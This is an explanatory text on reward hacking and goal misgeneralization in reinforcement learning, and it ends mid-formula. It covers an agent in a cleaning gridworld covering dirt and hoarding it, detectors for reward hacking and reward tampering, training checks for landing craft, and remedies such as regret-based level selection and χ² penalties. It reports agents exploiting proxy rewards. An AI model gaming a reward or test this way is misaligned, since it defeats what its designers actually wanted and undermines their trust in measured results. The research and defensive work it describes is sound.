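Osei reports that the trained agent found two exploits without being directed to either: hiding dirt, and picking it up without ever delivering it. The evidence for hiding dirt is clear, since the agent covered two patches. The evidence for the second exploit is weaker because the reported numbers conflict. An increase from 20 to 23 means that three cells stopped looking dirty. Since two were covered and nothing was delivered, the agent must still have been carrying the dirt from the third. But when Osei checks the totals for the same episode, she reports an increase of only two.

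The reward makes hiding dirt attractive as well as easy. Covering dirt and picking it up both raise the proxy by 1 straight away, but an agent that picks up dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up more. A delivery earns nothing further. Covering also takes a single action, which an untrained agent will soon try by chance, while a delivery takes a long sequence of correct actions. (When Osei penalised both exploits, another agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two loads.)

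The experiment covers one agent trained on the proxy, in one layout that Osei designed to have this gap. It shows that an ordinary learning method can find such an exploit, but not how reliably this happens. Training more agents with different random seeds and layouts would take little compute and would measure that reliability for this small world.

### Can a program detect the exploitation?

Watching thousands of episodes takes too long, so several researchers have tried to automate the search for exploits. Pan and colleagues compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a policy they trusted, but none of their detectors worked well on every task. An unusual policy isn't necessarily bad, and the designer may have no trusted policy for comparison.

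*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors. One compares the proxy reward with the true reward in each episode, and another looks for a falling correlation between them. The other four look for unusual sequences of actions, abnormal patterns of reward, scores far outside the usual range, and unauthorised access to the code that calculates the reward. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3 per cent involved reward hacking. The combined detector found 81.7 per cent of the hacking episodes (its recall), and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct (its precision).

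These percentages correspond to about 459 episodes with hacking. The detector found about 375 of them, missed 84 and raised about 103 false alarms. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common hacking is. If only 2 per cent of episodes involved hacking and the detector made errors at the same rates, 1,000 episodes would produce about 16 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

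Shihab and colleagues chose the detector's thresholds using the same labelled episodes they used to measure its performance, which can inflate the results. However, they kept whole combinations of environment and learning method apart for testing, and moving individual thresholds changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.03 to 0.06. The tuning therefore probably explains only a small part of the result.

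A more important limitation is that two of the six detectors need the true reward. These two also matter most, since removing either lowers the F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76. A designer who can calculate the true reward for every episode already has most of what they need to find reward hacking. Still, a simple threshold on the ratio of the two rewards reached an F1 score of only 0.51, so the rest of the system apparently helps. But Shihab and colleagues removed the detectors one at a time, so their results don't show how well the other four would work without any true reward.

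Whether an agent counts as reward hacking also depends on the chosen true reward. For the simulated robots, the experts' true objectives included energy efficiency, so an agent that runs fast but wastes energy could count as hacking a reward for speed, even if its designer only wanted speed. A true reward without a tilt limit would have led to the opposite error, because the landing of Chowdhury and Joshi's tilted rocket would have counted as a success.

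Shihab and colleagues list 15 environments, five learning methods and ten random seeds for each combination. If they ran every combination, their 15,247 episodes come from 750 training runs, or only about 20 episodes per run. Yet they report that hacking usually appears between episodes 200 and 800. The episodes must therefore be a selection from longer runs, and both the 21.3 per cent and the precision depend on how the researchers chose them.

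Their evidence about simulator exploits is limited, because almost 90 per cent of the hacking episodes fell into three other categories. The remaining episodes, about 47, cover simulator exploits, reward tampering and interference with the agent's own reward processing combined.

Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new title adds language models, and the emphasis has moved to stress-testing the evaluator. The figures above come from the original July 2025 version and should not be used as a general accuracy rate for detecting reward hacking. Such a detector can help a designer choose which episodes to watch, but it can't replace a success measure.

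### Monitoring a training run

For a flight task, a designer can combine the available checks in a simple routine:

1. At regular intervals, save the policy and fly about 100 test episodes without further learning. Record the proxy return, each of its terms and the success rate separately.
2. Watch some of these episodes, including those with the highest returns.
3. Compare the best results with what is physically possible.
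4. Fly the same policy in a second simulator, together with a controller that is known to work.

The two records from the first step are most useful side by side.

| Proxy return | Success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning the task |
| Rises | Falls, or stays low | The agent may be exploiting the reward |
| Falls | Rises | The reward gives too little weight to success |
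| Falls | Falls | Training has become unstable |

A low success rate early in training isn't alarming, because shaping rewards are supposed to rise before the first landing. It becomes suspicious if it stays low while the proxy return approaches its maximum. A fall after a period of success is worth investigating sooner, but a single fall is weak evidence, since the success rate of Jiang and Yang's landing policy fell partway through training and then recovered. The measured rate also varies by chance, typically by about 4 percentage points for 100 flights with a true success rate of 80 per cent.

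Logging each term of the reward separately often shows where the extra points come from. For the delivery drone that hovered near its platform, the log would have shown points for being slow and stable growing while landing bonuses stayed at zero. For CoastRunners, it would have been useful to log the number of targets hit more than once.

The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found are a reason to test often and save every policy. If the success rate collapses between two tests, the designer can go back to the last good policy and compare it with the failing one. The sudden changes are also a reason to repeat the whole routine after switching to a larger network or a longer training run, even if the reward has not changed.

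Watching only a few episodes can miss an exploit that the agent uses occasionally. If it appears in 5 per cent of flights, 20 random flights have a 64 per cent chance of including it, and 60 flights have a 95 per cent chance. Sorting the flights by return speeds up the search, since an exploit that raises the return a lot should be common near the top. But sorting would not have helped in Osei's gridworld, where hiding the dirt and removing it scored almost the same. The designer should therefore also watch some flights chosen at random, from a camera angle that shows the craft's height, tilt and distance from the pad.

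A perfect score was the clue in Feldt's case. A designer can calculate in advance what a perfect score would require. Suppose a craft starts at rest 50 metres above the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared, and its engine can slow its fall at the same rate. The quickest gentle landing is to fall freely for 25 metres and then brake at full power for the other 25. Each half takes √(2 × 25 / 1.6) = 5.6 seconds, so the landing takes 11.2 seconds. If the agent lands gently from this start in nine seconds, either the calculation or the simulator is wrong. A program can also check at every step that the craft has not gained more energy than its engines and the wind supplied.

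Such limits catch only impossible results, and a policy can exploit small simulator errors without exceeding them. A second simulator helps catch these cases, because an exploit that depends on one program's handling of collisions or large numbers will rarely work in another. The boat circling in the lagoon exploits the reward, so it would earn its points in any faithful copy of the game.

A policy may also fail in the second simulator for ordinary reasons, such as a different motor delay, so the trusted controller has to fly there too. If both controllers do badly, the two simulated crafts probably differ too much for a fair comparison. If the trusted controller flies well but the learned policy fails, the policy depends on something specific to the first simulator. The policy may be using an exploit, or it may have learned one craft's characteristics too precisely, and the video should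 help show which.

A designer who has no second simulator can change the first one. Halving the time step exposes many faults in how a program calculates contact and fast motion. In Feldt's case, storing numbers with more digits would have produced an enormous force instead of zero. For a policy trained in Tayal's fast simulator, the designer can add the missing air drag.

Two simulators can still share an omission. Neuroflight's hot motors would have gone unnoticed in both unless one of them calculated the current.

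## Testing which goal the agent learned

An agent can earn its reward without cheating, in a simulator with no faults, and still have learned behavior that only coincided with the task during training. The craft described earlier trained with the pad in the middle of the screen and kept landing there after the pad had moved.

### Why a correct reward does not settle the goal

Suppose two designers train this craft in the same simulator, with the same random numbers. One gives a point for landing on the pad and the other for landing in the middle of the screen. As long as the pad stays in the middle, every flight earns the same under both rewards. The advantages and updates are therefore also the same, and the two runs end with identical networks. How this network behaves when the pad moves depends on how it is built, its random starting parameters and which features it picks up most easily,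 not on which of the two rewards the designer wrote.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions without which the problem can't arise. Training has to be varied enough for the agent's skill to carry over to new conditions, and some other goal has to go together with the intended one in training and come apart from it later. They expect agents to learn the other goal when it is easier, for example because it relies on simpler features or gives reward more often. For the craft, "the middle" is a fixed place, while "the pad" is a number that the network has to read and compare with the craft's own position. (If the craft measured its position only relative to the pad, it could not confuse the two.)

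More training of the same kind does not help, because the agent would behave the same way under either goal. The designer has to test it in a situation where the two goals would lead to different behavior.

### Separating what coincided in training

The designer starts by listing everything that was always true of a successful landing in training, then changes one item at a time.

| What coincides in training | Test flight | Landing that reveals the wrong goal |
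|---|---|---|
| The pad is in the middle of the screen | Move the pad to the left | In the middle, on bare ground |
| The pad is straight below the start | Start the craft off to one side | Straight below the start |
| The pad is the only flat ground | Add a second flat area | On the flat area without a pad |
| The pad is the only orange object (for a craft with a camera) | Lay an orange sheet beside a grey pad | On the sheet |

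An agent may have a low success rate in such a test because it learned the wrong goal or because it flies badly in unfamiliar conditions. To tell which, the designer also has to record what the craft did when it failed. Here are invented results for two craft, each flown 100 times with the pad moved to the left.

| Outcome | Craft A | Craft B |
|---|---|---|
| Lands on the pad | 8 | 8 |
| Lands intact in the middle | 85 | 3 |
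| Lands intact somewhere else | 2 | 4 |
| Crashes or runs out of time | 5 | 85 |

Both craft succeed in 8 per cent of flights, but craft A still flies skilfully to the wrong place, while craft B has lost its skill. The flights that start off to one side serve as a control. A craft that reaches a central pad from the side can fly sideways, so if it misses a pad on the left, the miss is less likely to be due to lack of practice.

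The success rate should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. Suppose the pad extends 0.2 units on either side of its centre, and the test places that centre anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability. A craft that always lands at 0, wherever the pad is, will still land on the pad in a quarter of the flights. A success rate of 25 per cent would therefore be no evidence that the craft had learned anything about the pad.

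*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system may have a badly specified goal and also generalise it badly, so a designer needs to test both the reward and the goal the agent learned.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, using video games that generate a new level for each episode. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives 10 points and is the only source of points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

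The agent that ran to the end could have been trying to reach the wall or trying to move right. Further experiments to distinguish between these goals supported "move right".

The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made agents go for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped more. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident.

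A later experiment shows why this baseline matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result would look like partial success. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it did run straight past coins.

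Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to where the cheese was.

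In the other maze, the mouse trained on a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Either choice is consistent with the training reward, which didn't distinguish colour from shape, but the agent learned the wrong goal if the designer wanted it to seek lines.

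An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the task for its own sake. In one game, an agent got points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward without increasing it.

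*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added a case in which the agent had the information it needed to notice its mistake. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing it for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses. In another test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck and visited no spheres. The agent earned poor returns in both tests, but only the anti-expert test showed a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal.

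These experiments are several years old, and they show that the failure can occur in worlds whose designers deliberately made the features coincide. Later work addressed how many levels that separate these features an agent needs, and how to find such levels when nobody knows which features coincide.

### Training on the layouts where the agent falls furthest short

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels worked because Langosco and colleagues knew what to move. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a training rule that automatically finds levels that separate the right goal from a wrong one. A level is one layout of the world, such as one position of the pad. It separates the two goals if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can do badly on the right one.

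The rule relies on regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a given level:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return in the level

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the regret in whatever mix of levels makes regret largest. The following invented example compares the two for a craft that gets 1 point for landing on the pad. The pad is away from the middle in 1 per cent of the training layouts, and a perfect pilot could land on it every time.

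| Policy | Return, pad in the middle | Return, pad elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lands in the middle | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Looks for the pad but flies slightly worse | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The average favours the policy with the wrong goal. Regret favours the other one by a wide margin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each rule. Real training stops at a policy that is only close to the best, so let ε be the largest shortfall allowed, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If separating levels make up no more than a fraction ε of training, then some policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal counts as close enough under the average. It loses at most one point in each separating level, so its average is at most ε below the best. The theorem shows only that training could end at such a policy. Whether it does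 depends on which goal is easier to learn, which the theorem does not cover.

If a policy can see which level it is in, and its maximum regret is within ε of the minimax optimum, then its return is within ε of the best possible on every later mix of levels from the same simulator. A perfect policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets after training. If the agent cannot see everything that matters, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

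Selecting training levels by high regret rather than low return avoids levels that no policy can solve. If walls block every route to the pad, every policy has a return of zero, so selecting for low return would favor that level even though the agent can learn nothing from it. Its regret is also zero, so a program that selects for high regret will not choose it.

#### How rare levels become common

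In practice, a second program acts as the adversary and chooses the training levels. The simpler version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, and alternates between sampling new levels and training the agent on the stored ones. Suppose it samples 10,000 pad positions, 100 of them away from the middle, and keeps the 500 with the highest regret. If the craft always lands in the middle, those 100 have far more regret than the rest, so they are all kept and make up 20 per cent of the training levels instead of 1 per cent. As the craft learns to find the pad, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

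A more advanced version also makes small random edits to stored levels, so one useful level can lead to many similar ones.

Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible return. One estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the exact best return with a program that solves each maze, to simulate a better estimate than designers usually have.

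#### What happened in three mazes

The experiments used three gridworlds with a mouse. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and only the cheese gives reward. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. The experiments varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and then tested every policy on 256 separating levels.

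When trained on a fixed random mix, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner world and the keys-and-chests world until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the dish world, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the 2 per cent that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. A designer who moves the pad in a few per cent of flights still has to test whether that was enough.

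Regret-based training worked with rarer separating levels. In the corner world, every version led the mouse to the cheese when these levels made up 1 per cent of training levels, and some versions did so at lower shares. The most advanced combination, which edits levels and uses the exact best return, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

The methods failed in some conditions. If the share of separating levels is zero, a program that only replays levels it has sampled has no separating levels to replay. Editing solves this only if an edit can turn an ordinary level into a separating one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The edits in the main experiments could not do this. In a further experiment with edits that could, the mouse learned the right goal even when the share was zero.

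The game with keys and chests revealed a weakness in the regret estimate. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one of them. Its highest recorded return and its current return are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary drops the level, even though the true regret is 2. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary random training. The extra freedom to edit seems to have made the problem worse.

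For a landing simulator, the method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual layouts, where designers have usually checked it least. Someone still has to make the pad's position adjustable, because no choice of training levels can separate two features that the simulator always puts together.

### Which features win, and what remains from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which goal an agent will learn, rather than prevent it from learning the wrong one. Their agents see an eight-by-eight maze as an image and have to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gets 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

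Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then copied each agent and trained every copy further on one of eight objects, which gave another 96 agents and a total of 108 for the main analysis. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The test mazes contained two objects instead of one. Adding one new colour and two new shapes made 24 objects, and so 276 pairs. Training had never rewarded any agent for choosing one object over another. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes per pair and counted which object the agent reached first.

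To check whether the agents' choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices from the difference between two scores, using the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices between clips. No set of scores could reproduce the choices of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A designer could therefore test an agent on some combinations of features and make a good guess about the others.

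#### Shape and colour

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. A cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depends on the particular shapes and colours, which may explain why the mouse preferred the yellow gem to the red line. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. A designer who trains a drone on an orange pad with a white cross should therefore test the orange and the cross separately rather than assume that shape will have more influence.

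#### Early goals persist

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to go for crosses, but it kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. Agents trained in two stages generally showed the same pattern. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more but developed only a weak preference for crosses.

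Brown and Young explain this with a small model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value depends on the numbers for its features, and a higher value makes the agent more likely to go to it. The model simulates training by raising the numbers for the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed target.

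Suppose the values of an object's features must add up to a target of 1.4, every value starts at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond then raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. When training switches to a red cross, red is already at 0.7, so red and cross split the remaining 0.7 equally, which raises red to 1.05 and cross to 0.35.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
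|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The last row reproduces all the effects. The value of red has grown, the cross has gained only half as much as it would have alone, and the diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowered it. In a maze with a green diamond and a green cross, this agent would prefer the diamond, although it had most recently trained on a cross. In the real model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young estimated these effects from the agents' choices.

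They then used the model to predict the choices of agents it had not been fitted to. The table gives the average error in the predicted choice frequencies, measured as KL divergence (zero is perfect).

| Prediction based on | Training histories left out of the fit | Two-stage agents, after fitting only to single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
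| The last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing the earlier stage clearly helps, but knowing the order adds little on average. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning method and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent, so the size of these effects could well differ in other setups. Their results don't show whether language models keep early goals in the same way.

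For flight, the result matters because designers often train in stages. A craft might train first over a central pad and then in wind. If the pad stays central in the second stage, nothing discourages a habit of flying to the middle, just as training in a maze with only a red cross does nothing to discourage an earlier preference for diamonds. If the second stage moves the pad, the habit loses reward. The main experiments do not show how long an old preference lasts when later training works against it.

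### What counts as a goal

All these experiments infer a goal from behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has a behavioural objective if it acts as though it were maximising some reward. Neither this definition nor the one used by Shah and colleagues requires the agent to represent a goal internally, so a designer can apply either one by having the agent fly the craft and watching where it lands.

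A craft that always lands in the middle may just be following a fixed rule, and saying it has a goal might add nothing. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the behaviour. One treats the policy as an agent with an unknown reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule. They average the probability of the observed behaviour over many possible rewards, and separately over many possible devices. They attribute a goal to the policy only if the agent explanation makes the behaviour more probable.

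For example, a tester divides the ground into ten zones and releases the craft from five different points, and it lands in the middle zone every time. If each zone is equally likely to be the craft's goal, and the craft reaches its goal 90 per cent of the time, the probability of these five landings is about 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059. If the craft instead came down in a random zone each time, the probability would be 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so the landings strongly favour the agent explanation.

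A sceptic can reply that the list of devices should include one that always flies to the middle. If that device gets a prior probability of 10 per cent, it alone contributes 0.1, enough for the device explanation to score higher. The result therefore depends on the prior probability given to the fixed rules. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sides in a small gridworld, but acknowledge that one natural way of modelling the agent, training a new one for every possible reward, is intractable in practice.

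The other camp studies what the network has learned to value. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes internally represented goals, which include an explicit learned model of the reward and less obvious representations that do the same job. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* describes agents that judge plans by a learned value function, a critic's estimate, because the reward arrives only after they act. Training makes the value function resemble the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, and there the agent follows its value function. The title of Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, states a related point. The policy-gradient update fits this view, since the network can learn from the reward without representing it.

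Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person's learned values lead them never to take it, so the reward can't change those values. Byrnes says this choice is sensible from the person's own point of view, but an agent with the wrong goal would also find its choices sensible, and that is a failure for the programmer who wrote the reward.

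The goals of the agents in this section are hard to infer from their value functions, though, because these agents do not plan. PPO uses its critic only during training, and the trained policy chooses actions without it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give high values to the end of the level. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour whenever the two differed.

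Ngo and colleagues' broader definition avoids this by allowing for goals represented anywhere in the network, but someone then has to find them. Brown and Young mention a 2023 study in which Mini and colleagues identified circuits that drive a maze-solving network towards its target. Such evidence can support a claim about goals that behaviour alone cannot settle. Finding circuits takes much more work than moving a pad, and a designer would still want to move the pad to check whether the circuit does what it seems to do.

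The disagreement matters most when a designer decides how to respond to a failure. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with one model of how the world moves and another of what is rewarding. Better predictions will help if the agent fails because it predicts motion badly, but if its model of the reward is biased, they will only make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. The agent's behaviour gives a first indication of which fault it has, as with the two craft that each landed on the pad in 8 flights out of 100.

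It is also unclear how often agents keep their skill while pursuing the wrong goal. In an online discussion, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one participant recalled a test in which a system mostly did strange things, and another concluded that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is not the usual outcome. A respondent accepted this for current systems but not for more capable future ones. The experiments above can't show how often it happens, because their designers chose worlds in which the skill would carry over and the goal might not. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary tasks in which nobody had arranged a coincidence.

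## Repairing a reward or limiting how hard it is optimised

A designer who finds a fault can rewrite the reward and train again, but the new reward may have another fault. More systematic remedies either correct the reward or limit how far training can exploit it. The available remedies depend on whether the designer has a known exploit, a policy that already behaves acceptably, people who can compare episodes, or only doubts about the reward. These remedies are meant for faulty rewards. An agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward needs different training conditions, such as the layouts that minimax-regret training selects.

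Most of the tests used gridworlds and simulations of traffic, epidemics and diabetes treatment, so it is largely unknown how well the remedies work for a landing or hovering craft.

### Charging the agent for a known exploit

If the designer knows the exploit, the simplest remedy is to subtract points whenever the agent uses it. Osei did this in her cleaning gridworld, where the proxy reward counts cells that don't look dirty and the true reward counts loads of dirt delivered to the bin. She defined a cost of 1 for every patch of dirt that the agent covers with a rug, and of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over a whole episode,

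increase in proxy reward = true reward + cost

This holds exactly, because a patch can stop looking dirty in only three ways. Delivering its dirt adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. Covering the dirt, or picking it up and never delivering it, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. The agent can carry only one load at a time, so nothing counts twice.

Given the identity, a limit on the cost guarantees a minimum number of deliveries for a given rise in the proxy. If the program blocks the covering action, the cost is at most 1, which occurs when the agent is still carrying a load at the end. An episode that raises the proxy by 3 must then include at least two deliveries. The guarantee doesn't force the agent to clean, since an agent that does nothing also satisfies it. Osei derived the guarantee for hard limits of this kind but did not train an agent with one.

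Osei subtracted 2 points for each unit of cost during training. The agent stopped covering dirt, delivered two of the four loads, and earned the same final proxy reward as the agent trained on the proxy alone. Osei writes that it also stopped leaving dirt undelivered, but she reports a cost of 1 for this agent. Since it covered no dirt, it must have been carrying a load when time ran out.

Discounting may have contributed to this. An agent that picks up dirt 30 steps before the end gains 1 point immediately. At her discount factor of γ = 0.95, the 2 points it loses at the end are worth only 2 × 0.95³⁰ = 0.43 when it picks up the dirt. Picking up the dirt and keeping it is therefore better than leaving it on the floor, though delivering it is still better.

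The penalty alone may not have been enough. The agent with the penalty also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty.

The main drawback of this remedy is the knowledge it requires. By Osei's identity, subtracting the cost from the increase in the proxy gives the true reward, so a designer who can write this cost function could also have written the true reward. In flight, a designer could penalise the delivery drone for every step it hovers above its platform, but that penalty is not an exact cost function, and the drone might find another way to collect points. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that constraints only shift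 the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

### Staying close to a policy that already works

Laidlaw and colleagues' own remedy requires a reference policy, meaning one already known to behave acceptably, but the designer doesn't need to know the exploit. For a landing craft, the reference policy could be the hand-written routine that comes with Lunar Lander.

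They argue that designers usually imagine typical behaviour and write a reward that measures success under that behaviour. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = average of [ (proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy × (true − mean true)/σ_true ]

Here σ is the standard deviation, and frequently visited states get more weight. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits.

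The delivery drone shows why the correlation can break down. With a good landing routine, points for being slow and level near the platform go together with success. The routine only passes through that state, but the drone that learned to hover spent most of its time there, where the points no longer indicated success. Similarly, high average speed goes with short journeys when people drive normally, but the trained cars in the traffic simulation stopped indefinitely on a motorway ramp, which people hardly ever do.

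Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This gives a clear threshold, but a policy that exploits the reward but still does slightly better than a poor reference policy doesn't count as reward hacking.

#### The penalty for unfamiliar states

To keep the correlation useful, they penalise the agent for visiting states and actions much more often than the reference policy does. Let μ be the share of time that the trained policy spends in a given state taking a given action, and μ_ref the share for the reference policy. (Both shares discount later steps.) The penalty uses a quantity called the χ² divergence:

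χ² = average of (μ/μ_ref − 1) over the trained policy's visits

They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of the standard deviations above. If the right-hand side is positive, we can tell without measuring the true return that it has improved.

Suppose a reference policy spends 2 per cent of its time hovering just above the pad, and r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) = 0.6. The trained policies in the table hover more than the reference policy but divide the rest of their time in the same proportions as it does.

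| Time spent hovering | χ² | Proxy gain needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.09 standard deviations |
| 50% | 11.8 | 2.06 standard deviations |

The larger the change in behaviour, the larger the gain in proxy reward must be for the change to be safe. If the trained policy enters a state that the reference policy never visits, the χ² divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

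Developers of language models use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the probabilities of actions in each state, usually by KL divergence. Small differences in action can add up over a long task. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A drone that tilts slightly more than the reference policy at every step could also drift a long way. The χ² divergence also penalises visits to unfamiliar states more heavily. If the agent visits a state 25 times as often as the reference policy does, that state's contribution is proportional to 25 in the χ² divergence, but to the logarithm of 25, about 3.2, in the KL divergence.

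The program can't calculate the shares directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. They estimate the ratio μ/μ_ref from its output, then train the agent with PPO on the proxy reward minus the penalty.

#### Results in five tasks

They tested the penalty in the tomato-watering gridworld, in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations (traffic, pandemic and diabetes) and on a language model. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. The table gives the median true return over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

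| Task | Proxy only | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

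The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in every task. In traffic and diabetes, it also achieved more than 80 per cent of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, it achieved only about 11 per cent. (The agent trained on the true reward to water tomatoes did worse than the one with the penalty, so that training had not found the best policy.)

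These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true return. A designer without access to the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theorem gives a value for the strength, but that value depends on r, which is also unknown.

The other drawback is that the penalty discourages good behaviour that the reference policy never shows. If the hand-written lander always descends slowly, the penalty would discourage a quick descent even if it was safe.

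### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

A designer may be fairly sure that the proxy correlates with the true reward but not know how the two differ. For this situation, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to maximise its worst-case return over all rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy.

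Searching through all these rewards would be impossible, but the worst one has an exact formula. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

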